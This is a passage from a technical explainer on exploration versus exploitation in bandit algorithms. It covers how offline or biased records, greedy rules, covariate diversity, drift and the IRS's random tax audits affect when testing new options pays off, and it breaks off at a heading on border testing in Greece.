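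Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Online Pricing with Offline Data*, study how much past sales records can help a seller who will set prices for another $T$ periods. Suppose a shop has always charged \$20 and sells an average of 60 units a week. At a price of $p$ dollars, weekly demand could be $100-2p$, which makes \$25 the best price, or $80-p$, which makes \$40 the best price. Both predict the same average sales at \$20, so the shop can't tell them apart by collecting more data at that price, but it might by charging a different price for a few weeks.

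When all $n$ past prices are identical and lie at a distance $\delta$ from the best price, Bu and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable regret is of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{T},\ \max\left(\frac{T}{n\delta^{2}},\ \frac{\log T}{\delta^{2}}\right)\right\},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed $\delta$, the records don't improve the growth rate of regret until $n$ reaches about $\sqrt{T}$. Regret then falls in proportion to $1/n$ until $n$ reaches about $T$, after which further records at the same price bring no improvement in the rate. For 10,000 periods, those boundaries are around 100 and 10,000 records, apart from constant factors. If past prices varied, regret is usually of order $\sqrt{T}$ or $T/(\min(n,T)\,\delta^2+nw^2)$, whichever is smaller, so a large enough set of varied prices keeps reducing it.

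Regret is higher when the old price is closer to the best one, because the seller has to move away from the old price to learn how demand responds, and doing so loses more revenue if that price was nearly right. If it was exactly right, even unlimited records at that price leave regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Bu and colleagues consider only pricing rules that perform acceptably on every demand line they allow, so the seller accepts this regret as protection in case the old price is wrong. A seller who kept the old price would lose an amount proportional to $T\delta^2$, which, apart from constants, is less than $\sqrt{T}$ as long as $T$ is below $1/\delta^4$. Keeping a good old price can therefore be better over a short horizon and worse over a long one, although the seller doesn't know $\delta$.

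Uneven records cause similar trouble when the options are separate. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) compares UCB with its cautious counterpart, the lower confidence bound rule (LCB), which chooses the option whose plausible range has the highest lower end. For a single decision, the worst-case regret of either rule depends on the number of records for the least-tried option, regardless of the total.

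Suppose 100,000 customers have seen the incumbent and 5.0% of them bought, while 200 have seen the challenger and 4.5% bought. With an error setting of 0.05, Sentenac and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 5.4% for the incumbent and 14.1% for the challenger. If the challenger continued to convert 4.5% of customers, UCB would show it to about 21,000 more before switching to the incumbent, losing about 106 sales. LCB would keep using the incumbent, leaving it unknown whether the challenger was better.

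Sentenac and colleagues measure regret against both the best option and the policy that produced the records. On both measures, UCB does better if the horizon is much longer than the records or the records cover the options evenly, while LCB does better if the horizon is short and the records are uneven. Their algorithm, OTO, uses an exploration budget to choose between the two. Each cautious choice, past or still to come, adds a small allowance to the budget. OTO follows UCB only when the budget covers the worst plausible shortfall from exploring, and otherwise follows LCB. In their experiments, OTO did best with the allowance parameter set between 0.1 and 1, where zero reproduces LCB and large values approach UCB.

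### Records from somewhere else

Past records can be precise and still mislead if they come from a different setting. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, give the example of a company that launches a product in Singapore and has sales data from the United States. They prove that, without outside information about how far the two markets might differ, no rule can be guaranteed to benefit from such data when the markets match and still do no worse than ordinary UCB when they don't.

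The proof compares two possible new markets with identical past records. Option 1 is slightly better in the first, consistent with the records, but option 2 has become better in the second. A rule can reduce regret in the first market only by rarely trying option 2, which leaves it with too little evidence to recognise the second market. Unlimited past data would not help, because the records are the same in both cases. However, the theorem is a long-run result. With its constant set to one, it applies only to rules that improve on UCB's regret rate in the first market by a factor of more than $4\ln T$, or about 37 at 10,000 decisions. It does not settle whether a rule could safely achieve a smaller reduction over a medium-run horizon.

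Cheung and Lyu's solution, MIN-UCB, requires the team to supply a bound on the difference between each option's old and new averages. For each option, the rule calculates one upper limit from new results alone and another from old and new results together, with an extra margin for bias, then uses the smaller of the two. If the team can't supply any bound, MIN-UCB is the same as UCB.

Whether the existing data settle the question depends on the size of the bound relative to the gap between the options. Suppose the challenger has converted 4.5% of a very large number of customers abroad. If its rate at home can differ by at most 0.3 points, it can't exceed 4.8%, and a test against the 5.0% incumbent is pointless. If the rate can differ by a full point, the challenger might convert 5.5%, and the foreign records haven't settled the question. If a team instead describes the likely difference with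 a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a million foreign records are about as informative as records from 1,700 customers at home, and a billion would be scarcely more informative.

A single bound on the total mismatch can also be too crude. Old records might still predict how phone users differ from desktop users but mislead about prices, because a competitor has since cut its own. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that a learner with only such a bound can suffer substantial regret in the worst case, even if it knows the old model exactly. They therefore allow for bias separately in each direction, meaning each weighted combination of features. For a case with features $x$, their upper limit is the prediction from past records plus a margin for thin coverage, based on $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$, and a margin for possible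 bias in that direction. Like MIN-UCB, their algorithm uses new results alone when those give a tighter limit. In simulations, it gained most when the records were plentiful in directions with little bias.

Han and colleagues also provide a version that estimates the allowances as results arrive, but by Cheung and Lyu's theorem it still cannot guarantee a gain in every environment. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) extends the work to prices that depend on each customer's features, where adapting the earlier method directly leads to unnecessary regret.

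### Random tax audits

Some organisations need to learn about cases they would rather not choose, even if the results won't improve their later choices. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, has traditionally used targeted audits to recover unpaid tax and about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate how much tax people underreport across the whole population. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to study whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

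Henderson and colleagues simulated audit policies using data from random tax audits from 2006 to 2014, treating each year's sample as the population. Each policy could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, using 500 features of each return, and received the results a year late. Every policy selected returns at random for the first two years. After that, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted how much extra tax each audit would find. The team ran every policy on 20 random subsets of the data.

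They also designed a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS). In the two versions shown here, it spends 80% of the budget on the returns with the highest predictions. It groups the other returns by predicted value and selects the remaining audits at random, with better odds for the more promising groups. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the estimate can be corrected for the uneven odds. For instance, a return with a 1-in-50 chance counts as 50 returns.

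| Policy | Tax found | Bias of the population estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding less than \$200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | \$43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| ABS, favouring revenue | \$41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, favouring precision | \$40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | \$41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
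| 10% random, estimate from random audits only | \$41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| All random | \$12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Keeping 10% of audits random reduced revenue by \$2.3 million, or 5%, compared with the greedy policy. Each random audit after the first two years cost about \$5,500. The confidence intervals for the two policies overlap, so the true cost could be smaller. Revenue fell to \$38.7 million with 20% random audits and \$33.1 million with 40%. Random audits also burden more people who owe little or nothing.

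Further exploration did not increase revenue in these simulations. The policies already had 1,200 random audits from the first two years, which covered the range of returns far better than the same number of targeted audits would have. The later random audits did improve the population estimate.

Whether that estimate is better depends on how the agency will use it. The typical error in a year's estimate, including both bias and random variation, was 34.2% for the revenue-focused version of ABS, 21.5% for the greedy policy and 10.5% for the policy with 10% random audits and a model-based estimate. ABS was therefore the least accurate for a single year, despite being nearly unbiased. But averaging several years reduces random error without reducing a consistent bias. If the yearly errors are independent, averaging four years reduces the standard deviation of the ABS estimate from 31% to about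 15.5%, slightly below the greedy policy's bias. Federal guidance from 2018 also called for unbiased estimates from agencies, and Henderson and colleagues regard methods that don't guarantee them as unacceptable for many public uses. An organisation without such a duty might reasonably prefer the model-based estimate.

The study also shows a weakness in using uncertainty to guide exploration. A UCB-style policy selected more high-income people for audit than the greedy policy did, but its audits did not find more tax. Audit results vary more at high incomes, and the model's measure of uncertainty could not separate this variation, which more audits would not reduce, from uncertainty due to a lack of data.

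These costs come from simulations on a sample of returns that the IRS had already audited, while the full population exceeds 130 million returns a year. They also leave out deterrence. Some taxpayers might stop complying if they knew the IRS would never audit returns like theirs, so random audits could bring in revenue that the study does not count.

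## Check whether ordinary operation will supply the missing data

Normal operation may soon supply data that the existing records lack. Suppose the challenger's expected rate of 4.5% applies only to phone users, and the team expects it to convert 5.2% of desktop users. The incumbent's rate is 5.0% on both devices. A greedy rule that uses each customer's device will show the challenger to every desktop user, so data on it will arrive daily with no expected loss of conversions. This is free exploration, learning that comes as a by-product of choices that already look best. Whether the data also help estimate the challenger's rate among phone users depends on how far results from desktop users carry over to them.

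### Two treatments and two types of patient

A clinic has two treatments, A and B, and two equally common types of patient. It scores each result as points above or below the usual recovery. Treatment A adds 2 points for type 1 patients and takes away 2 for type 2. Treatment B takes away 1 point for type 1 and adds 1 for type 2. The clinic doesn't know these figures, but it knows that each treatment's effects on the two types are equal and opposite, so it has only one number to estimate for each treatment.

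The clinic tries each treatment on one type 1 patient. B gives a typical score of −1, but A gives an unluckily low −1.5. The greedy rule therefore gives B to type 1 patients, which is a mistake. But the same estimates imply that A adds 1.5 points for type 2 patients and B adds only 1, so type 2 patients get A. A then gives a typical score of −2 in a type 2 patient, which implies +2 for type 1. Averaging this with the earlier −1.5 gives +0.25, which is above B's −1, so the rule corrects both choices. Except in a tie, one type always gets A and the other gets B, so results for both treatments keep coming in.

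If the clinic kept a separate average for each type, the mistake could last. After the same two results, type 1 patients would get B, and the clinic would learn nothing about how A works in them from its results in type 2 patients. It would keep giving B to type 1 patients unless B's average for them fell below −1.5, and every later type 1 patient would lose 3 points. Variety among patients helps only if the model can apply a result from one type to the other.

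### Covariate diversity

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, state a general condition for this kind of learning, which they call covariate diversity. A covariate is a feature of a case. In their model, each option has its own coefficients, and its expected reward is the weighted sum of the features. If $u$ is the difference between the estimated coefficients of two options, the greedy rule gives option 1 to the cases $X$ for which $X^{\top}u$ is positive. Covariate diversity requires a constant $\lambda_0>0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

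$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u\geq 0\}\big]\Big)\geq\lambda_0 .$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much information the selected cases give about the combination of features they cover least. The full condition requires that each option keep getting some cases, however wrong the current estimates are, and that those cases vary in every direction. In the clinic, $X$ is 1 for type 1 and −1 for type 2, and $\lambda_0$ is one-half.

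The condition holds for many feature distributions centred on zero, such as a truncated normal distribution or independent features that are equally likely to be 1 or −1. It fails if the model has an intercept, a constant that can make an option better or worse for everyone. An intercept acts as a feature that equals 1 in every case, so if $u$ is −1 for that feature and 0 for the others, $X^{\top}u$ is always −1 and option 1 gets no cases. This is a serious restriction because a model of conversion rates would normally include an intercept.

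For two options, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's regret grows no faster than $\log T$, the best possible rate, if covariate diversity holds and few cases are close to a tie. They first show that each option gets at least a fixed share of the cases, and then that the information about each option, the sum of $xx^{\top}$ over the cases that received it, grows in every direction in proportion to time. After $t$ decisions, the smallest eigenvalue of that sum is very likely to be at least $\lambda_0t/4$.

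These guarantees are loose. For the clinic, they imply at least 50 results for a given treatment after 400 patients, with 99.3% probability, though the expected number is 200. The bound on regret is even looser. With three features between −1 and 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bound at 10,000 decisions is typically several times the largest possible regret. A team can use the theorem to identify the kind of data that helps, but needs simulations to judge how much it helps over a medium run.

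Researchers disagree about how often real data are varied enough. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* questions whether many practical settings meet this condition. In *RIE-Greedy*, Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2026) note that the condition is hard to check and that free exploration may fail under drift. But *RIE-Greedy* and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) find that randomness in fitting the model or in a reference policy can also supply trials.

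### Greedy-First

A team can settle this question while the system runs. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts with the greedy rule and explores only if the data show that the rule is failing. After an initial $t_0$ decisions, it checks the smallest eigenvalue of each option's information matrix at every step. If any falls below $\lambda_0t/4$, the algorithm switches permanently to a rule that forces trials of each option. Greedy-First's regret grows no faster than $\log T$, even without covariate diversity and with more than two options.

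If $\lambda_0$ is unknown, Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it as half the smallest eigenvalue at $t_0$, divided by $t_0$. This estimate can delay the switch. If the option with the least information stops getting cases just after $t_0$, its eigenvalue stays constant while the threshold rises, and the algorithm doesn't switch until decision $8t_0$. With $t_0=1{,}000$, this is decision 8,000, which leaves little time to benefit if the system will make only 10,000 decisions. Reducing $t_0$ to 100 would move the switch to decision 800, but a very short initial period risks an unnecessary switch. Bastani and colleagues advise making $t_0$ much larger than the number of options multiplied by the number of features.

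They tested Greedy-First on randomly generated problems with two options, three features and 10,000 decisions, running each scenario 1,000 times. When covariate diversity held, the greedy rule had the lowest regret, and Greedy-First matched it because it never switched to forced exploration. Adding an intercept violated this condition. The greedy rule's average regret then grew in proportion to time, and Greedy-First did best. It switched in only 69 runs in one scenario and 139 in another, in which the Thompson sampling rule used for comparison had a wrong prior. At least 86% of runs in each scenario therefore used no forced exploration.

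Bastani and colleagues also prove that, without covariate diversity, their lower bound on the greedy rule's chance of success rises with less noise, fewer options, more initial trials, larger gaps between options, and a larger share of cases for which each useful option is best. By these criteria, the checkout page is a poor candidate for the greedy rule, because a single customer's outcome has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points and the expected gap is half a point.

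Results on four medical datasets were mixed. The greedy rule and Greedy-First did best on brain recordings and eye movements, but the greedy rule got stuck making poor choices on fetal heart data. The fourth task was to choose a low, medium or high dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The greedy rule never chose the high dose, yet it had the lowest regret because very few patients needed that dose. Greedy-First detected the missing data, switched to exploration and did worse than the greedy rule over the patients available. Exploration would have overtaken the greedy rule over a longer horizon. The result also depends on counting every wrong dose equally. If mistakes were more harmful for patients who needed the high dose, the greedy rule would do badly.

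Bastani and colleagues cite a much larger comparison by Bietti and colleagues, in which the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit rules on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

### Small random differences between cases

Less variety is needed when every result provides information about every option. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) studies a model in which each option has its own features, such as an article's length, and one shared set of coefficients determines all the rewards. The model adds a small random disturbance to the features in each round. This approach, called smoothed analysis, tests whether a method's worst failures still occur after small random changes. Unlike in Bastani and colleagues' model, the same option can be best every time.

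Raghavan and colleagues compare a greedy rule that updates after every $Y$ decisions with any other rule on the same problem. If the other rule's Bayesian regret (expected regret averaged over the prior) is $R_0(T)$ over $T$ decisions, the greedy rule's is at most about $Y\,R_0(T/Y)$. The greedy rule's regret therefore grows at nearly the best possible rate.

The proof shows that the greedy rule's data could reproduce what the other rule would have learned. For example, if a case lies halfway between two past cases, the average of their results has the right expected value but only half the variance of a new result, so random noise is added to correct the variance. With enough varied data in each batch, the same method can simulate a new result for any relevant case. After $t$ decisions, the greedy rule therefore has at least as much information as the other rule would have after $t/Y$.

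The guarantee is weaker over a medium run because $Y$ must be large when the disturbances are small. Ignoring logarithmic factors, $Y$ must be about $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the disturbance. If $\rho$ is 0.1, $Y$ is about 100, and the guarantee allows the greedy rule about ten times the other rule's regret when that regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

The shared coefficients also matter. Raghavan and colleagues note that an earlier result by Kannan and colleagues covers options with separate coefficients, but only if the greedy rule starts with a lot of data. A team is unlikely to have that much data on a new and unfamiliar option.

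### Many good options

Even without varied cases, a greedy rule can do well if there are many good options. If bad luck makes it drop one, it will probably keep another that is nearly as good. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) shows that this effect becomes important when there are at least about $\sqrt{T}$ options for $T$ decisions, such as 100 options for 10,000 decisions. The paper assumes that the share of options within a small distance of the best possible reward is proportional to that distance.

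Trying every option even once can sacrifice a lot of reward, so Bayati and colleagues first select some at random and run the greedy rule on those. For yes-or-no results, selecting about $\sqrt{T}$ options gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. For normally distributed results, they select about $T^{2/3}$ options and prove a weaker regret bound of about $T^{2/3}$.

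They also ran simulations with 300 options and 8,000 decisions, using features from a letter-recognition dataset and artificial rewards. The greedy rule limited to about 90 randomly selected options had the lowest average regret, ahead of Thompson sampling and a UCB rule. With only eight options, the ordinary greedy rule did much worse.

The proof for yes-or-no results covers options with success rates up to nearly 100%. The greedy rule is less reliable when rates are low. Suppose 100 headlines have click rates spread evenly between 0 and 5%. After one trial of each, typically two or three have drawn a click. Their averages will always stay above zero, so the greedy rule never returns to the other headlines, whose averages are zero. The best of the two or three typically has a click rate of about 4%, while the best of all 100 is close to 5%.

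*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* obtains similar guarantees without assuming a prior. When the options lie on a continuous scale, its upper bound on the greedy rule's regret is lower than the bound for a rule with slower regret growth until about 12,000 decisions. Because this compares upper bounds, the actual regret of the two rules may cross at a different point.

### Wrong beliefs that the data confirm

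Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give a much less favourable account in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. They assume that the team knows a finite set of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function assigns an expected reward to every option. The greedy rule finds the function that best fits the data and chooses the option with the highest expected reward under that function. They prove that the rule's regret grows more slowly than time, whatever data it starts with, if and only if the problem has a form of partial identifiability they call self-identifiability.

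A worse option is self-identifiable if knowing its true average reward is enough to prove that it isn't the best. A problem is self-identifiable if every worse option in it is. For example, suppose a clinic knows that the success rates of two treatments add up to 100%. If it learns that one succeeds 40% of the time, it knows that the other succeeds 60% of the time and is better, even if it has never tried it.

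The property is sufficient because repeated trials of a worse option show its average reward. Only finitely many values are possible, so the estimate eventually identifies the correct one, and the greedy rule stops choosing that option. If the property fails, there is a decoy, a false reward function under which a worse option has its true average reward but is the best option. Unlucky early results can make the decoy fit the data best. The greedy rule may then keep choosing the worse option, and the results will continue to match the decoy.

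A machine with an adjustable dial can have this problem. Suppose the team knows that output follows a curve of the form $c-(a-m)^2$, where $a$ is the dial setting, but doesn't know the best setting $m$ or the maximum output $c$. The true values are $m=0.5$ and $c=0.80$. A false curve with $m=0.2$ and $c=0.71$ predicts exactly the output that the machine gives at 0.2. If the team settles on 0.2, it can collect data forever without learning that 0.5 would be better. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all problems with curves of this kind.

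The checkout page also fails the test, because knowing that the incumbent converts 5.0% of customers doesn't reveal whether the challenger converts 4.5% or 5.5%. In contextual bandits, Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy rule can succeed with a linear model and sufficiently varied features, which agrees with the earlier results, but may fail if one option has a feature the others lack. They also show that partial identifiability makes the problem easy for any reasonable rule, meaning one that stops choosing an option once the data show it is worse.

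Slivkins and colleagues' result is compatible with the greedy rule's success when there are many options. They keep the number of options fixed and let time run without limit, so even a small permanent loss per decision eventually dominates. Over 8,000 decisions, settling on an option slightly worse than the best of 300 may lose very little reward. They also warn that the probability of getting stuck may be tiny and that the constants in the favourable bounds may be large. With two options and reward functions that differ by as little as 0.01, the bound includes a factor of 40,000 before the logarithm. A team with a medium-run horizon can use the theorem to find out whether its system could get stuck, but must estimate separately how likely that is and how much reward it would lose.

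### Users who explore for themselves

On many platforms, users choose the options and learn from other people's results. A user who expects to make several choices has a reason to experiment. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, ask whether such experimentation is enough for the whole group to learn. Their examples include people who share ways of prompting an AI tool. In the model, each user makes a fixed number of consecutive choices between two options, sees all earlier results and follows the plan that is best for them.

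Suppose each user makes five choices and wants as many successes as possible. Option 1 is known to succeed 60% of the time, while every success rate for option 2 is equally plausible. The first user does best by trying option 2, which raises the expected number of successes from 3 to about 3.09. If that trial fails, the user switches to option 1, and five choices are too few to make another trial worthwhile for any later user. If option 2 really succeeds 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that the group abandons the better option after one trial.

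Banihashem and colleagues prove that this kind of failure has a positive probability for any fixed number of choices per user, provided the cost of each trial is small. The user group's Bayesian regret then grows in proportion to time. The result holds whether users care about their total, best or worst result. The lower bound they prove on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of choices per user, so failure may be rare when each user makes many choices.

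There are exceptions. If neither option's result ever varies, and each user makes two choices but cares only about the better result, the first user will try both and everyone will know which is better. But Banihashem and colleagues conclude that, in general, a platform still needs to arrange some exploration itself.

### Signs that free exploration is failing

The simplest warning sign is an option whose count stops growing. The team should check recent counts as well as totals, separately for each important group of cases. If an option normally goes to 2% of a shop's 50 daily customers, a week in which nobody gets it would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks. If the mix of customers hasn't changed, the rule has probably stopped choosing that option.

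Another sign is uncertainty that stays flat in one region, which growth in the total amount of data can hide. If the earlier counts of 6,000 desktop users and 40 phone users grow to 12,000 and 43 over a few months, the total almost doubles, but the standard deviation for phone users falls only from 0.96 to 0.95 percentage points. In a model with many features, the team can track the uncertainty term $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$ for the cases it cares about, using a separate matrix for each option if the options have separate coefficients. The term should roughly halve each time the relevant data double.

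A flat count doesn't prove that the rule has made a mistake, because a good rule also stops choosing an option that is worse for everyone. The team can use the break-even condition to decide whether to run a test. For phone users, the challenger has an expected shortfall of half a point and a standard deviation of 0.95 points, so a test is worthwhile only if at least about 2,300 phone users remain. If fewer remain, the team should keep the incumbent for that group and accept that it won't find out whether the challenger was better.

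## Estimate how fast what is learned goes out of date

Suppose enough phone users remain, and the team runs the test. The break-even condition assumes that the challenger's conversion rate will stay the same from the first of those users to the last, but it may change if a competitor cuts its prices, a browser update slows the page down, or different people start visiting the shop. Employers face the same problem when applicant quality changes, a case that Li and colleagues simulate for résumé screening.

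Drift affects the value of exploration in two opposite ways. First, it renews uncertainty. Take the team whose 4,350 past customers had reduced the standard deviation of its estimate to 0.3 points, which put the break-even horizon at 2.57 million decisions. Suppose the challenger's true rate wanders up or down by about 0.1 points a week while nobody sees the challenger. Variances add, so after 16 weeks the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.3^2+16\times0.1^2}=0.5$ points and the break-even horizon is about 70,000 decisions. After 91 weeks the standard deviation is back to 1 point and the horizon is back to about 1,900, so a test that wasn't worth running at first may have become worthwhile.

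The other effect is that drift can shorten the useful life of whatever the next test finds.

### How long a finding lasts

In the simplest model, a finding has the same probability $h$ of becoming useless at each decision. This works like a discount factor of $1-h$. With $H$ decisions remaining, the weights add up to

$$1+(1-h)+\dots+(1-h)^{H-1}=\frac{1-(1-h)^{H}}{h}.$$

This is the number of drift-free decisions that the remaining $H$ are worth. It never exceeds $1/h$, the average life of a finding.

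| Chance of expiry per decision | 1,000 remaining | 3,000 remaining | 10,000 remaining | 100,000 remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 2,592 | 6,321 | 10,000 |
| 0.0005 | 787 | 1,554 | 1,987 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 632 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The checkout test on 145 customers breaks even at about 1,900 decisions, and roughly 1,700 of them have to come after the test. If $h$ is 0.001, the decisions after the test together count for at most 1,000. The test then loses 0.73 expected sales and recovers at most 0.42, however long the shop keeps the page. Repeating the test each time its result expires doesn't help, because each repetition has the same expected loss.

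For a shop with 50 customers a day, $h=0.001$ means that a finding lasts 20 days on average. Findings would have to last about 34 days on average for a test of this kind to be worthwhile. If results take 14 days to arrive, half the findings at $h=0.001$ would expire before anyone could use them, and the required average rises to about 46 days.

The model assumes that findings expire completely and at a constant rate, while the incumbent's rate stays the same. Real changes may come in clusters, or leave part of a finding intact. For the weekly wandering described above, the model understates the expected gain from acting on a finding. If a rate is as likely to go up as down and doesn't tend to return to a usual level, the last measurement remains the best guess about its future, so the expected gain from acting on it doesn't shrink, although the team becomes less sure of it.

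A less obvious assumption is that the team notices when a finding expires and goes back to the incumbent. Suppose each expiry gives the challenger a new rate, drawn from the team's original prior. A team that has adopted the challenger and doesn't notice will lose an expected half a percentage point on each later customer. Averaged over all possible test results, the loss is 80 sales per 100,000 customers after expiry, compared with a gain of 42 before it. If findings last 5,000 customers on average, a team that notices at once can recover up to 2.1 expected sales from the test. A team that never notices does best to drop the challenger after about 2,100 customers, and recovers only 0.4, which is less than the test cost. Most teams would fall between these two cases, because they keep seeing results for the page they have adopted.

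### Why more change can call for less exploration

Management writers have often treated a changing environment as a reason to explore more. Posen and Levinthal (2012) tested this idea in *Chasing a Moving Target* by simulating organisations that chose one of ten options in each of 500 periods. Each choice gained or lost one unit. The options' success rates came from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

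The organisations estimated each option's success rate by averaging all its past results. They chose option $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{10q_i/\tau}$, where $q_i$ is the estimate and $\tau$ sets the amount of exploration. When $\tau$ is close to zero, this is the greedy rule. At 0.5, an option with an estimate of 80% is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with an estimate of 70%. Posen and Levinthal simulated 25,000 organisations, divided among five values of $\tau$ from nearly 0 to 1. To add turbulence, they gave each period a fixed probability of a shock, from 0 to 32%. In a shock, each option had a 50% chance of having its success rate redrawn from the original distribution.

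Without shocks, the best setting was $\tau=0.56$. It rose as the probability of a shock increased to about 1% per period, then fell over most of the remaining range. At 1%, an option's success rate lasts 200 periods on average, which is long enough to find a good option and use it. At 8%, it lasts 25 periods, which is short when there are ten options to learn about.

To see why, Posen and Levinthal froze the organisations' estimates at period 400, measured how much less accurate they were by period 500, and compared this with organisations that kept learning. When shocks were rare, making them slightly more common quickly eroded old knowledge, so an organisation gave up less by exploring and gained more new knowledge. As shocks became more frequent, the gain in new knowledge levelled off and then declined, because much of what an organisation learned soon went out of date.

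A lower best setting for $\tau$ doesn't always mean fewer exploratory choices, because shocks also make the estimates more alike. An option that looked excellent will probably get worse after a shock. The variance among the estimates was nearly a third lower with 8% shocks than with none. An organisation with a fixed $\tau$ therefore switches options more often as turbulence rises, and part of the recommended reduction in $\tau$ only offsets this extra switching. The setting also matters less when shocks are very frequent, because an organisation can't learn much with any setting.

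The direction of change matters too. The best level of exploration was higher when shocks tended to improve the options, because organisations saw their current option doing better and credited that option, without finding out that the others had improved as well.

The simulated organisations give results from before a shock the same weight as later ones, which is a serious handicap. A learner that discarded stale results would notice changes sooner and might gain more from exploring. The 1% turning point is therefore specific to this model, but any learner would still face the two opposing effects.

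### Limits on what any rule can achieve

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe drift without assuming any particular pattern. They set a variation budget $V$, an upper limit on the total change in expected rewards over the horizon. At each step, the change that counts is the largest for any option:

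$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{k}\left|\mu_{t+1}(k)-\mu_t(k)\right|\leq V,$$

where $\mu_t(k)$ is option $k$'s expected reward at decision $t$. One jump of 12 points uses as much of the budget as 12 monthly changes of 1 point.

They measure regret against someone who always knows which option is currently best. For $K$ options, they prove that the lowest worst-case regret any rule can guarantee is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor logarithmic in $K$. With a fixed budget $V$, ten times as many decisions multiply this regret by about 4.6, compared with 3.2 under the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for options that don't change. If $V$ grows in proportion to time, so does the regret.

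The proof uses a kind of drift that is especially hard to learn from. It divides the horizon into blocks and makes one randomly chosen option slightly better in each block. The advantage is too small for any rule to reliably identify the better option before the block ends. For 10,000 decisions and a budget of 1, the blocks last about 460 decisions and the advantage is about 4.6 points, ignoring constant factors.

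Real drift may be much milder than this. The theorem also requires a budget of at least $1/K$, or 50 percentage points for two options. If the conversion rate of one of two checkout pages changes by half a point each month, the changes will take more than eight years to add up to that much. For such a page, the theorem is more useful as an explanation of the trade-off between remembering and forgetting. Using fewer past results increases random error, but older results may no longer be true.

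Suppose 50 customers a day see a page whose conversion rate is about 4.5% and falls steadily by half a percentage point a month. An average of the last $n$ results has a variance of about $0.043/n$ and reflects the rate about $n/2$ customers ago. Its expected squared error is lowest when $n$ is about 2,000, or 40 days of traffic. If the rate fell one-eighth as fast, the best $n$ would be four times as large.

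A system can forget old results by discarding those past a set age, starting again at regular intervals, or giving each result less weight as it ages. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that versions of UCB using any of these methods achieve the best possible growth rate of regret for a given variation budget. But a team rarely knows the budget. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) reports that, in simulations with an unknown budget that grew over time, using a second bandit algorithm to choose the window length led to much lower regret than an ordinary sliding-window UCB rule.

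### Ignoring information that will soon expire

These methods improve the estimates, but the rule still explores as if every finding would last equally long. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) uses a choice between two coins to show how much reward this can lose. Each coin pays \$1 for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and at each step there is a 99% chance that it is replaced with a new coin drawn the same way.

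One toss of the second coin reveals which kind it is, but that knowledge is almost certain to be useless by the next toss, so the best policy is to keep tossing the first coin, which pays 99 cents on average. Thompson sampling draws a success rate of 1 for the second coin nearly half the time, so it keeps choosing that coin and earns at most 75 cents per toss. Adding many more such coins, nearly all of which always land tails, reduces its earnings to 2 cents or less per toss.

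Liu and colleagues' alternative, predictive sampling, draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards at each decision. It calculates what each option's expected reward would be now if that sequence were true, and picks the option with the highest. When an option never changes, its current success rate can be worked out from the future rewards, and the rule makes the same choices as Thompson sampling. For the second coin, later tosses mostly involve other coins and provide little information about the present one. The rule's estimate for the present coin therefore always lies between about 0.25 and 0.75. This is below the first coin's 0.99, so the rule never tosses the second coin.

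In their simulations, predictive sampling did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment. But the rule needs a model of how rewards change, and sampling whole futures can require a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues give an exact method for one class of problems with normally distributed rewards and an approximation for another class. *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (2023) develops a neural-network version because the original method does not scale efficiently. A team can use the main idea without either algorithm. A team choosing between testing a page layout it will keep for a year and testing a banner for a two-week sale has more reason to explore the layout, other things being equal.

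### Border testing in Greece

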